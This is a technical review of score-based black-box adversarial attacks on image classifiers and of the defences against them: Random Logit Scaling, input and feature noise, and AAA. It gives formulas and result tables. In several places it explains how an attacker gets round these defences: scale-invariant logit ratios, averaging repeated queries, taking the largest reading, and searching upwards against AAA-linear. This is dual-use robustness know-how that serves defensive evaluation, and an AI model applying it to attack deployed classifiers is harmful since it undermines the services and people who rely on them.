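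Fu and colleagues also changed how Square Attack accepts candidates. In one version the attacker sometimes accepted a worse candidate at random, in another it did so less often over time, and in a third it switched between lowering and raising the margin. With noise of 0.02, the WideResNet-50 kept between 53.1% and 56.2% accuracy in all three cases. Changing the acceptance rule does not make each reading more accurate, so an attacker needs larger steps or more readings of each picture to overcome the noise.

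## How does randomly scaling the logits mislead the attacker?

A defender has to keep noise weak to protect the labels of ordinary pictures. Random Logit Scaling has no such limit, since a positive factor of any size keeps the logits in order. Dashtbani and colleagues published the method in 2026 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal. For every query, the defender draws a new factor $m$ from a uniform distribution between two positive limits $a$ and $b$, and returns the scaled logits:

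$$z' = m\,z, \qquad m \sim \mathcal U(a, b)$$

The main tests use two ranges, 0.5 to 10 and 0.5 to 1,000.

### The order stays and the margin jumps

If the service turns the scaled logits into probabilities, the ratio between any two of them is the original ratio raised to the power $m$:

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \frac{e^{m z_i}}{e^{m z_j}} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{m}$$

When class $i$ is ahead of class $j$, the original ratio is above 1, and so is every positive power of it. For logits (5, 3, 1), the ratio of the top two probabilities is about 7.4. A factor of 0.5 reduces it to 2.7, and a factor of 3 raises it to 403. An honest customer gets the same label either way, but the confidence changes from 0.867 to 0.665 or 0.998.

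The margin the attacker sees is $m$ times the true margin. With the narrow range, a true margin of 2 can appear as anything from 1 to 20, and an attacker who sends the same picture twice may see 4 and then 14.

In random search, a small scaling factor makes a candidate look like progress, and a large one makes it look like a setback. Suppose a candidate lowers the true margin from 2 to 1.6, and the attacker compares it with a fresh reading of the current picture. With the narrow range, the attacker sees a drop 61% of the time, and widening the range to 1,000 lowers this only to 60%.

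The width of the range matters much more to an attacker who stores the lowest reading, as Square Attack does. After 1,000 readings at a true margin of about 2, the smallest factor is typically about 0.51 with the narrow range and 1.5 with the wide one. With the narrow range, the candidate with a true margin of 1.6 beats the stored reading only if its factor is below about 0.64, which happens about once in 70 tries. With the wide range, its factor must be below about 1.9, which happens about once in 730 tries.

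Random scaling disrupts gradient estimation because the difference between the factors applied to two nearby queries outweighs the difference between their true margins. Suppose the true margin falls from 2 to 1.998 over a distance of 0.01, a slope of −0.2. If the logits are multiplied by 3 for the first query and 4 for the second, the attacker sees margins of 6 and 7.992 and calculates a slope of about +199.

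### Results against ordinary attacks

Dashtbani and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 pictures from each dataset, with 10,000 queries per picture. They used the four attacks from the noise comparison, plus ZO-signSGD, which estimates a gradient and keeps only its signs, and BruSLeAttack, which changes a small number of pixels. The table gives the success rates at the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05.

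| Network and range of $m$ | NES | Bandits | Square Attack | SignHunter | ZO-signSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-18, CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| No defence | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 to 10 | 79.4% | 25.7% | 59.85% | 18.8% | 64.2% |
| 0.5 to 1,000 | 73.0% | 1.6% | 43.05% | 17.9% | 65.4% |
| **VGG-16, CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| No defence | 99.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85.3% |
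| 0.5 to 10 | 55.1% | 13.3% | 34.4% | 21.3% | 48.1% |
| 0.5 to 1,000 | 47.1% | 2.7% | 21.6% | 15.9% | 43.1% |
| **ResNet-50, ImageNet** | | | | | |
| No defence | 99.3% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |
| 0.5 to 10 | 57.8% | 54.2% | 59.6% | 24.5% | 51.8% |
| 0.5 to 1,000 | 56.9% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 21.4% | 48.5% |

With the wide range, Random Logit Scaling beat every noise defence on these three networks without lowering accuracy. On ImageNet, Square Attack had a success rate of 48.5% against Random Logit Scaling and 75.5% against the best noise defence. On a fourth network, a WideResNet-28, input noise of 0.02 did slightly better against NES, holding the attack's success rate to 78.3% compared with 79.6% for Random Logit Scaling, but it lowered accuracy by almost four points.

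The results across attacks mostly fit the calculations above. NES takes new readings at every step, and widening the range hardly affects it on ResNet-50. It also uses only the signs of its estimate, so an enormous error in one step does no more damage than a moderate one. Bandits carries its estimate forward, so a single huge error can spoil many later steps, which probably explains its collapse.

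With the wide range on ImageNet, Square Attack's remaining successes took only 13.8 queries on average. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported a median of 11 queries against an undefended ResNet-50, so the initial stripes and first few squares are enough to cause misclassification for about half of the pictures. The defence apparently stops most attacks that need more guidance, but it can't protect pictures that a nearly blind search can get misclassified.

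A larger perturbation budget makes a blind search more effective. When Dashtbani and colleagues doubled the budget to 0.1, Square Attack succeeded on 85.5% of images against ResNet-18 and 86.9% against ResNet-50, even with the wide range. It needed an average of 38 and 28 queries, respectively. With the tighter $\ell_2$ budget of 5 on ImageNet, its success rate fell to 12.3%, while Bandits still succeeded on 65.8% of images after an average of 7,866 queries.

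BruSLeAttack also remained fairly effective against the defence. On ResNet-18, changing up to 10 of the 1,024 pixels worked on 99.1% of pictures without a defence and on 54.1% with the wide range. With a limit of 30 pixels, the attack worked on 79.4% of pictures despite the defence.

Dashtbani and colleagues also varied the query budget. With the wide range, the attack's success rate was 44.5% at 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 queries, and 46.2% at 10,000. (They name neither the attack nor the network, but the figures are close to those for Square Attack on ResNet-18.) They conclude that the defence gives genuine robustness rather than just delaying the attack's success. The nearly constant success rate doesn't support this, because it shows only that one particular search stalled. In the same table, the success rate was equally flat against Adversarial Attack on Attackers, the fixed rule by Chen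 and colleagues, and the same paper presents an adaptive attack that gets past that rule.

In a later test, Javeri and colleagues ran Square Attack for 1,000 queries on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with the narrow range and measured a success rate of 59.8%, close to the 59.6% in the original test at 10,000 queries. The two papers share an author, so this is not a fully independent replication.

### Which distribution works best?

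To choose a distribution for $m$, Dashtbani and colleagues ran Square Attack on ResNet-18 with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They compared uniform distributions with normal distributions of mean 1. For the normal distributions, they set a minimum factor of 0.2 because a negative factor would reverse the order of the classes.

| Distribution of $m$ | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
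| Uniform, 0.5 to 10 | 69.3% | 388 |
| Uniform, 0.1 to 10 | 57.9% | 79 |
| Uniform, 0.5 to 100 | 60.4% | 22 |
| Uniform, 0.1 to 100 | 52.7% | 41 |
| Uniform, 0.5 to 1,000 | 53.0% | 21 |
| Normal, standard deviation 5 | 88.5% | 1,211 |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 76.9% | 1,398 |
| Normal, standard deviation 100 | 49.8% | 42 |

The spread of the factors matters more than the shape of the distribution. For an attacker who compares logit margins, the ratio $b/a$ determines how hard the attack is, since doubling both limits would double every reading and leave every comparison unchanged. The uniform rows roughly follow this rule. The success rate falls from 69.3% at a ratio of 20 to about 53% at ratios of 1,000 and 2,000, although a ratio of 100 protected slightly better than a ratio of 200. Lowering the bottom limit from 0.5 to 0.1 therefore helps the defender about as much as raising the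 top limit tenfold.

Success rates on the full test set are also about ten points higher than in the main comparison, at 69.3% instead of 59.85% for the narrow range and 53.0% instead of 43.05% for the wide one. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since sampling error on the main comparison's 1,000 pictures is only about 1.6 points, and Dashtbani and colleagues don't explain it. The higher figures are safer to use because they come from ten times as many pictures.

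### When the probabilities reach 0 or 1

Large factors have another effect if the service returns probabilities. For the top class $t$, the formula for its probability after scaling is

$$\frac{1}{p_t'} = 1 + \sum_{i \neq t} \left(\frac{p_i}{p_t}\right)^{m}$$

The ratios in the sum are all below 1, so they shrink towards zero as $m$ grows, and the top probability approaches 1. With logits (5, 3, 1) and $m = 10$, the runner-up has a probability of about two in a billion, and the top probability rounds to exactly 1 in the usual 32-bit format. An attacker who subtracts the two probabilities then gets the same margin for many different pictures and can't tell from it which picture is better.

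Javeri and colleagues suggest that this contributes to the defence's effect. For ten ImageNet pictures and 200 Square Attack queries each, they measured the angle between the true gradient and the gradient implied by the defended scores. Under Random Logit Scaling, some angles were near 0° and others near 90°. They hypothesise that the scaling turns some outputs into 1 for the top class and 0 for the others, which leaves a gradient of almost zero. Moderate factors would be expected to produce the small angles, because multiplying a logit margin by a constant changes the length of its gradient but not the direction. An angle calculated for one fixed factor also doesn't capture the attacker's main difficulty, which is that the two readings it compares are scaled by different factors.

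Scaling the logits by a fixed factor can produce the same flatness. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Raina, Tan and colleagues made a film-review classifier overconfident by dividing its logits by a small constant. Its accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, while its clean accuracy stayed at 89.0%. They call this an illusion of robustness because an attacker can remove most of the gain by rescaling the logits to undo the overconfidence. Random Logit Scaling is harder to undo this way because the attacker doesn't know the factor for any one query.

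### A loss in which the factor cancels

The attacker doesn't need to know the factor if the loss ignores scale. Researchers who test networks with full access to the weights already use such losses. The standard attack in that setting, projected gradient descent (PGD), follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, but this gradient vanishes when the top probability is close to 1. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 network on which almost every component of the gradient was zero, so PGD failed. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work much better. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, multiplied a network's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, which changed the measured robustness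 but none of the network's decisions. Their attack avoids the problem by using angles between internal features and weights, which a black-box attacker cannot see.

The remedy that Croce and Hein proposed needs only the logits. Their Difference of Logits Ratio divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. With the sign that *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses, the ratio is

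$$R(z) = \frac{z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Like the margin, it falls below zero exactly when the classifier gives a wrong label. If the defender multiplies every logit by $m$, the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

The following figures are calculated from the definition of Random Logit Scaling, not taken from a published experiment. For logits (5, 3, 1), the ratio is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. Scaling by 0.5 gives (2.5, 1.5, 0.5) and a ratio of 1/2, and scaling by 10 gives (50, 30, 10) and a ratio of 20/40. The random factor cancels, so an attacker who receives the scaled logits gets the same ratio whatever the factor. In the earlier example of random search, the candidate (4.8, 3.2, 1.0) has a ratio of 0.42, so the attacker accepts it, while (5.1, 2.8, 1.2) has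 a ratio of 0.59, so the attacker rejects it. The attacker would make the same decisions against the undefended network, and each decision takes one query.

In the threat model of Dashtbani and colleagues, the service returns the scaled logits. They claim that the method also works against attacks that use other losses, because it corrupts the scores they all rely on. This is wrong for any loss in which the scaling factor cancels. An attacker can also divide the returned logit vector by its length, which recovers the direction of the original vector exactly. So on ImageNet, the defence hides only the overall scale and leaves the relative sizes of all 1,000 logits visible.

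The ratio is an imperfect substitute for the margin. If the logits change from (5, 3, 1) to (5, 3, 2), the margin is still 2 but the ratio rises to 0.67, so an attacker using the ratio would reject some steps that do not increase the margin. Croce and Hein's experiments suggest that this matters little. When they ran their improved version of PGD on 43 networks, average accuracy under attack was 49.5% with the margin and 48.5% with the ratio. Those attacks had access to gradients, but there is no obvious reason why the ratio should be much less useful in a black-box search. Square Attack with the ratio as its loss should therefore come close to its success rate against an undefended network. Neither Dashtbani and colleagues nor Javeri and colleagues tried this, and no other published test seems to exist.

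### If the service returns only probabilities

Converting the scaled logits to probabilities does not by itself restore the protection. Their logarithms still reveal the differences between the scaled logits, so the attacker can calculate the same ratio:

$$R = \frac{\ln p'_{(1)} - \ln p'_{(2)}}{\ln p'_{(1)} - \ln p'_{(3)}}$$

This version holds as long as the original class is on top and the service hasn't rounded the third probability to zero. The smallest positive number in the 32-bit format is about $e^{-103}$. With logits (5, 3, 1), the third probability falls below that once $m$ exceeds about 26. No factor in the narrow range is that large, but about 97% of those in the wide range are. The attacker can see when the third probability is zero and send the picture again, but with the wide range would need about 40 queries on average to get one usable answer.

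Rounding the probabilities hides more from the attacker. If the service returns six decimal places, the third probability in this example rounds to zero unless $m$ is below about 3.6. This happens for a third of queries with the narrow range but only about one in 320 with the wide range, and even then the remaining digits give only a rough value for the ratio. A defender who uses Random Logit Scaling should therefore return rounded probabilities and never the scaled logits.

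## Can the attacker average the randomness away?

If a defence randomises the scores, a black-box attacker can send the same picture several times and average them. Papers on these defences call this expectation over transformation (EOT). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) applied it to classifiers that transform their input at random, but the attacker there had full access to the network and averaged gradients rather than scores.

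If each answer carries an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of $k$ answers has an error of $\sigma/\sqrt k$. When the attacker averages $k$ answers for each of two pictures whose true margins differ by $\Delta$, the chance of ranking them correctly is

$$P(\text{right sign}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta\sqrt k}{\sigma\sqrt 2}\right)$$

In the earlier example, with a true change of 0.02 and noise of 0.1, a single answer per picture gives the right sign about 56% of the time. Averaging ten answers raises this to 67%, and 100 answers to 92%. But each candidate then needs $k$ queries, so at $k = 100$ the attacker can test only 100 candidates with 10,000 queries.

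Averaging can be worth the extra queries because most random changes make a picture worse for the attacker. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates lower the margin by 0.02 and the other 80 raise it by 0.02. With single readings, the attacker accepts about 11 improvements and more than 35 setbacks, so the margin drifts upwards. With $k = 100$, the attacker accepts about 18 improvements and 6 setbacks. Averaging also helps an attack that stores its lowest reading, as Square Attack does, because a lucky reading then lies much closer to the true margin.

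### What the average converges to

When the defender adds noise to the picture, the average does not converge to the true margin. It converges to the mean margin over a cloud of slightly different pictures, which Qin and colleagues call the Gaussian-smoothed function:

$$M_\nu(x) = \mathbb E_{v \sim \mathcal N(0, I)}\big[M(x + \nu v)\big]$$

If the noise raises the margin by 0.05 as often as it lowers it by 0.05, the changes average out to zero. If it raises the margin by 0.05 half the time and lowers it by 0.08 the other half, the average settles 0.015 below the true margin, and further queries don't remove that gap. The gap misleads the attacker only as far as it differs between the two pictures being compared, which are usually very similar.

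Nguyen and colleagues assume that when noise is added inside the network, the mean output equals the output without noise. If so, an attacker can recover the true scores by averaging. Their definition of success depends on the mean output, which averaging also estimates.

Clipping distorts the average in Boundary Defense. With noise of 0.1, the average score for a class with a true probability of zero is about 0.04, because clipping sets negative values to zero. The average still rises with the true probability, so the attacker can still use it.

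### Does the theory limit averaging?

Qin and colleagues argue that averaging has only a limited effect on input noise. Their theorem covers an attacker who estimates the gradient from one random direction per step and repeats both queries $k$ times. It assumes that the margin is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$ and its gradient with constant $L'$. For a constant step size $\eta$, it becomes

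$$\frac{1}{Q+1}\sum_{t=0}^{Q}\mathbb E\lVert\nabla M_{\mu,\nu}(x_t)\rVert^2 \le \frac{L\varepsilon}{(Q+1)\eta} + \eta\left[L^2L'd^2\Big(\frac12 + \frac{2\nu^2}{\mu^2 k}\Big) + \frac{\nu^2}{\mu}LL'^2d^{5/2} + \frac{\nu^4}{2\mu^2}L'^3d^3\Big(1+\frac1k\Big)\right]$$

As $k$ grows, the term $2\nu^2/(\mu^2k)$ approaches zero. The last term falls by at most half, and it grows quickly with the defender's noise. Qin and colleagues infer that an attacker gains little from averaging when $\nu/\mu$ is large.

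The inference fails for two reasons. First, the whole bracket is multiplied by the step size, so an attacker can still bring the bound to zero by taking more, smaller steps. Second, the term that survives averaging is an artefact of the proof. With unlimited averaging, the estimate is an exact finite difference of the smoothed margin, which satisfies the Lipschitz condition with the same constant $L$. Its expected squared length is then at most about $L^2d^2$, whatever the noise level. The bound therefore needs only the part of the bracket that applies to a noiseless classifier, and the defender's noise no longer slows the attacker's guaranteed progress.

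### Averaging against the noise defences

Qin and colleagues also tested averaging, with input noise of 0.02. The table shows success rates converted from their failure rates. The budget is fixed at 10,000 queries, so a larger $k$ leaves the attacker with fewer steps.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, $k=1$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | ImageNet, $k=1$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 69.9% | 83.8% | 87.9% | 64.7% | 80.0% | 82.9% |
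| SignHunter | 63.3% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 46.8% | 54.4% | 56.9% |
| Bandits | 30.4% | 41.8% | 45.7% | 39.6% | 47.7% | 51.0% |
| NES | 51.6% | 54.8% | 55.7% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.9% |
| ZO-signSGD | 50.7% | 55.2% | 57.9% | 17.5% | 15.8% | 13.9% |

Averaging made Square Attack, the strongest attack, considerably stronger without requiring extra queries. On CIFAR-10, the share of images that withstood it fell from 30.1% to 12.1%. This drop is hard to reconcile with the claim that averaging has a limited effect, although the gain from $k = 5$ to $k = 10$ was much smaller than the gain from $k = 1$ to $k = 5$.

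NES and ZO-signSGD did worse with averaging on ImageNet. An attacker who estimates gradients does better to spend the extra queries on new directions, because probing ten directions once each cancels as much noise as probing one direction ten times and covers more of the gradient. Averaging did help NES when Qin and colleagues multiplied the budget by $k$. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 51.6% to 65.8% at $k = 10$, but its successful attacks took 5,763 queries on average, up from 1,448.

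These two attacks also used a probe of 0.001, a twentieth of the defender's noise. A probe of 0.01 would have made the differences between margins about ten times larger, which improves the readings as much as averaging 100 answers, without extra queries. The weak results for NES are therefore better evidence about the choice of probe than about averaging.

Nguyen and colleagues ran Square Attack with averaging on CIFAR-10. For VGG19, the clean accuracies match those in their main comparison, so the two sets of results are comparable. With 10,000 queries, averaging ten outputs per candidate lowered VGG19's accuracy under attack from 27.1% to 3.2% with input noise and from 58.4% to 23.1% with feature noise. Feature noise still protects better, but most of its apparent strength came from testing it against an attack that did not average.

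The best $k$ depends on the query budget. Against VGG19 with input noise and a budget of 1,000 queries, Square Attack left 24.2% accuracy at $k = 5$ and 30.2% at $k = 10$, because using 10 queries per candidate allowed it to test only 100 candidates.

*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019), an older paper, is more favourable to the defender. It added noise to the outputs and tested two black-box attacks based on gradient estimation. The defence still significantly reduced their success when the attacker averaged samples and ran twice as many iterations. An attacker with full access to the network overcame the defence by averaging a small number of samples. A black-box attacker with a small probe needs far more samples for the same precision, because estimating a gradient from scores magnifies the noise.

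### Averaging against random scaling

Random Logit Scaling is harder to average away because its error is proportional to the margin. The figures in this paragraph are calculated from the defence's definition and assume an attacker who averages logits and divides by the mean factor. With the range 0.5 to 10, a single reading of a margin of 2 has an error of about 1.04, ten times the noise in the earlier example. Recognising a drop from 2 to 1.98 with 92% reliability would take about 10,800 answers per picture. The error shrinks with the margin near the decision boundary, so recognising a drop from 0.1 to 0.08 takes only about 22 answers.

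Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging with Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. The table gives the success rates.

| Defence | $k=1$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | $k=25$ | $k=50$ | $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 72.2% | 74.1% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 100 | 36.0% | 42.8% | 44.9% | 63.9% | 72.9% | 71.9% |
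| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 70.1% | 73.2% |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 92.8% | 83.7% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% | 94.9% | 91.4% | 84.9% |
| Output noise | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 88.9% | 84.4% |
| Feature noise | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 86.6% | 83.9% |

The left and right halves of the table come from different experiments. Up to $k = 10$, Dashtbani and colleagues used 2,000 pictures and allowed 1,000 candidates per picture, so the query limit rose from 1,000 to 10,000 along with $k$. From $k = 25$ they used 1,000 pictures and gave no separate limit. Their general limit of 10,000 queries would allow 400 candidates at $k = 25$ and 100 at $k = 100$. (They write that 10,000 queries correspond to 500 iterations at $k = 100$, but 500 iterations would need 50,000 queries.)

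A fixed limit of 10,000 would explain why success against input noise falls from about 95% or more at $k = 25$ to about 84% at $k = 100$. At $k = 100$, the success rates for all four noise settings lie within 1.2 points of each other. Averaging has probably removed most of the noise by then, and the attacks fail mainly because they run out of candidates.

The left half also looks low. It shows 56.8% success after 1,000 queries with input noise of 0.01 and a single answer per picture, whereas Javeri and colleagues measured 80.5% for the same attack, noise level, type of network and query limit. Square Attack without averaging reached 89.8% with 10,000 queries in the main comparison of Dashtbani and colleagues, more than the 82.7% shown here for $k = 10$ and the same limit. They do not explain the difference. The jump between $k = 10$ and $k = 25$ therefore does not reliably measure the effect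 of the extra averaging.

Comparisons within a column are safer. In every column, attacks succeed less often against random scaling than against any noise defence, by about ten percentage points at $k = 100$. But an attacker can choose $k$, and with the best choice the attack succeeds on at least 72.9% of pictures for every scaling range. In the main comparison, without averaging, Square Attack's success rate against the widest range was 43.05%.

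### Does a wider range force more averaging?

Dashtbani and colleagues say that an attacker must increase $k$ when the defender widens the range of factors. For an attacker who averages logits, the cost depends on the standard deviation of the factor relative to its mean. For a uniform distribution between $a$ and $b$, this is

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of } m}{\text{mean of } m} = \frac{b-a}{\sqrt 3\,(a+b)}$$

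The range 0.5 to 10 gives a ratio of 0.52, and 0.5 to 1,000 gives 0.58. The ratio cannot exceed $1/\sqrt 3$, about 0.58, for any positive range. The number of answers needed for a given precision grows with the square of this ratio, so the attacker needs only about 22% more queries when the upper limit rises from 10 to 1,000. This calculation is not a published result, but it contradicts the claim for logits.

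The measurements support the claim only for small $k$. At $k = 10$, the attack succeeded on 55.5% of pictures with the narrow range and 42.5% with the widest. At $k = 25$ the order reversed, with 62.5% for the narrow range and 75.7% for the widest. At $k = 50$ and $k = 100$ the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Rounding could account for this pattern if the attack computed its margin from probabilities. For logits (5, 3, 1), that margin rounds to exactly 1 once the factor exceeds about 8.7. About 14% of factors in the narrow range are that large, compared with more than 99% in the widest. Under the widest range, the chance that at least one answer reveals anything about the margin is therefore only 8% with ten answers and 56% with 100. The extra protection would then come from the digits lost to rounding, and a service that returned the scaled logits would not have it.

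The mean is also a poor way to combine readings of a logit margin scaled by a uniformly random factor. The largest of $k$ readings approaches the factor's upper limit times the true margin, and its error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$ instead of $1/\sqrt k$. Using the largest reading, an attacker would need about 175 answers per picture instead of 10,800 to recognise the drop from 2 to 1.98 with 92% reliability. An attacker who sees at least three logits can use the scale-invariant ratio, which needs only one answer. Dashtbani and colleagues tested neither method, so their results only show how well random scaling withstands averaging, a weaker attack than either.

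### The price of an answer

Against an undefended ResNet-18, Square Attack needed 115 queries on average. If averaging 100 answers per candidate makes the comparisons reliable, the same search takes about 11,500 queries. That exceeds the usual experimental budget of 10,000, but at 2.40 dollars per thousand queries the search would cost only about 28 dollars per picture.

Randomness therefore multiplies the number of queries the attacker needs by a factor that depends on the noise, the margin and how the attacker combines the answers. Dashtbani and colleagues state that their defence has no certified robustness guarantee, and none of the experiments establishes a number of queries below which a picture is safe.

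## Can fixed changes to the logits send the attacker the wrong way?

Averaging cancels out random errors but doesn't help against a fixed rule. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses such a rule, which makes the reported margin rise when the true margin falls. Random search and gradient estimation both try to lower the margin, so an attacker who trusts the reported scores makes the network more certain of the correct label.

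### Reversing the margin within intervals

To mislead the attacker, Chen and colleagues divide the range of margins into intervals of length $\tau$ and reverse the margin only within each interval. A margin from a higher interval is still shown as larger than one from a lower interval. They rejected the simplest option, reversing the whole scale, because doubtful pictures would get high scores and clear ones low scores, so honest customers could no longer rely on the confidence.

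The defender doesn't know the correct label, so $M$ here is the gap between the top logit and the runner-up. The defender first finds the midpoint of the interval that contains $M$, which Chen and colleagues call a loss attractor:

$$a = \left(\left\lceil \frac{M}{\tau} \right\rceil - \frac12\right)\tau$$

The target for the shown margin lies on the other side of this midpoint:

$$M_{\text{target}} = a - \alpha\,(M - a)$$

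The factor $\alpha$ sets how steeply the reversed margin rises. Chen and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ and $\tau = 6$ in their main tests of this version, called AAA-linear.

The first interval runs from 0 to 6, so its midpoint is 3. A true margin of 5 is 2 above the midpoint, so the target is 2 below it, at 1. Similarly, a true margin of 4 becomes 2, and 1 becomes 5. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 to 1 sees the reported margin rise from 1 to 2 to 5.

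In the earlier example of random search, the picture had logits (5, 3, 1) and a margin of 2. AAA-linear shows this margin as 4, for instance by returning (6, 2, 1). The first candidate lowered the true margin to 1.6, which now appears as 4.4, so the attacker rejects it. The second raised the true margin to 2.3, which appears as 3.7, so the attacker keeps it. Against an undefended network, the attacker would have made the opposite decision both times. Gradient estimation fails in the same way. With $\alpha = 1$, the shown slope within an interval is the negative of the true slope, so even an accurate estimate leads the attacker to raise the true margin.

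The shown margin jumps at the edge of an interval. A true margin of 6.1 belongs to the second interval, whose midpoint is 9, and appears as 11.9. If a candidate lowers the true margin to 5.9, the attacker sees 0.1 and accepts the candidate. Any further small reduction then looks worse to the attacker. The only candidates that beat 0.1 either move the true margin back towards 6 or change the label by lowering the true margin by almost 6 in one step. Longer intervals make such a large drop rarer. Chen and colleagues found that larger values of $\tau$ protected the network better but made the confidence less accurate.

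### Finding logits that fit the target

The target is a single number, but the defender has to return a score for every class. Chen and colleagues also wanted the returned confidence to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the pictures with a confidence of 80% have the correct label. A common way to calibrate a network is temperature scaling, which divides all its logits by a constant $T$. The top probability after this division becomes a second target, $p_{\text{target}}$. The defender then looks for logits $z'$ that come close to both targets:

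$$\min_{z'} \;\big|M(z') - M_{\text{target}}\big| + \beta\,\big|\max_i \operatorname{softmax}(z')_i - p_{\text{target}}\big|$$

The weight $\beta$, 5 in the main tests, sets how much the confidence counts relative to the margin. For every query, the defender starts from the network's own logits and improves them in 100 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser. These steps involve only the logits, so they take no longer for a large network than for a small one with the same number of classes. Fewer steps work almost as well. On CIFAR-10, accuracy after 100 Square Attack queries was 79.29% with 20 steps and 81.36% with 100.

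The two targets can conflict. Suppose two classes hold almost all the probability, the true margin is 5.9, and the calibrated confidence is 0.95. The target margin is 0.1, but that margin would give a confidence of only 0.52. With $\beta = 5$, the best compromise is a margin of 0.96 and a confidence of 0.72, which misses both targets. The shown margin therefore only approximates the reversed line. When Chen and colleagues plotted the true and shown margins during attacks, the shown curve was somewhat lower than the ideal one but still mostly moved opposite to the true margin.

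### The original results

Chen and colleagues reported that a WideResNet-28 with AAA-linear kept 80.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2,500 queries of Square Attack. Adversarial training, the best earlier defence in their comparison, kept 67.44%. The table gives the accuracy after 2,500 queries of each attack, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | No defence | Input noise | Adversarial training | AAA-linear |
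|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0.09% | 49.15% | 67.44% | 80.59% |
| SignHunter | 0.04% | 47.82% | 66.79% | 76.71% |
| SimBA | 3.95% | 64.34% | 75.85% | 83.36% |
| NES | 12.24% | 68.19% | 81.01% | 85.95% |
| Bandits | 41.03% | 41.65% | 76.25% | 78.36% |

Square Attack did almost all of its damage in the first 100 queries. Accuracy with AAA-linear fell from 94.84% before the attack to 81.36% after 100 queries and 80.59% after 2,500. The attack starts with stripes and large squares, some of which probably change the label in one jump. The smaller squares that follow move the margin too little to leave an interval. Repeating the test with five random seeds gave almost the same accuracy each time, averaging 81.00%.

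On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, a WideResNet-50 defended by AAA-linear had 62.51% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 51.11% for an adversarially trained network. Much of that difference comes from clean accuracy, which was 77.17% with AAA-linear and 66.30% with adversarial training. AAA-linear had a larger advantage at large perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5, its accuracy was 63.46%, compared with 25.19% for the adversarially trained network.

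QueryNet, an attack that trains substitute networks to imitate the target, did much better than Square Attack. It reduced accuracy with AAA-linear to 50.01% after 100 queries but made almost no further progress by 2,500. An attacker with a good substitute depends less on the returned scores to choose a direction. Chen and colleagues point out that QueryNet uses many test pictures, which an outsider may not have.

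They also ran Square Attack with the margin between probabilities or the cross-entropy loss instead of the logit margin. This made little difference, but they tested it only on adversarially trained networks with AAA-linear added, which were already hard to attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy after 2,500 queries was between 82.57% and 82.92% for all three losses.

### What if the attacker goes the other way?

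None of these attackers suspected that the scores pointed the wrong way, but one who does can keep the candidates that raise the shown margin. According to Fu and colleagues, feedback from the paper's reviewers revealed this weakness of AAA-linear. The published paper tests two such attacks, one that searches for higher margins and one that searches in both directions.

Chen and colleagues responded with a second version, AAA-sine, which replaces the straight lines with a smooth wave. This also removes the sudden jumps between intervals, which could reveal the defence. The formula that Fu and colleagues give for its target, with $\alpha = 0.7$ by default, simplifies to

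$$M_{\text{target}} = M + \alpha\tau \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi M}{\tau}\right)$$

For $\tau = 6$, the wave adds or subtracts up to 4.2. At a true margin of 4.5, the sine is −1, so the shown margin is 4.5 − 4.2 = 0.3. At 3, the sine is 0, so the shown margin is also 3. At 1.5, the sine is 1, so the shown margin is 1.5 + 4.2 = 5.7. The attacker again sees the margin rise as the true margin falls.

But the wave moves the shown margin the wrong way only between true margins of about 4.3 and 1.7. In the rest of the interval, the shown margin moves the right way. A search that only lowers the shown margin gets stuck near 4.3, where the shown margin reaches a low of 0.2, and one that only raises it gets stuck near 1.7, where it peaks at 5.8.

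Chen and colleagues tested both versions on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28 with 100 queries per picture. The table shows the accuracy under attack.

| Search | No defence | AAA-linear | AAA-sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downwards (ordinary Square Attack) | 39.38% | 81.36% | 78.34% |
| In both directions | 57.09% | 62.91% | 76.69% |
| Upwards | 94.78% | 57.31% | 76.41% |

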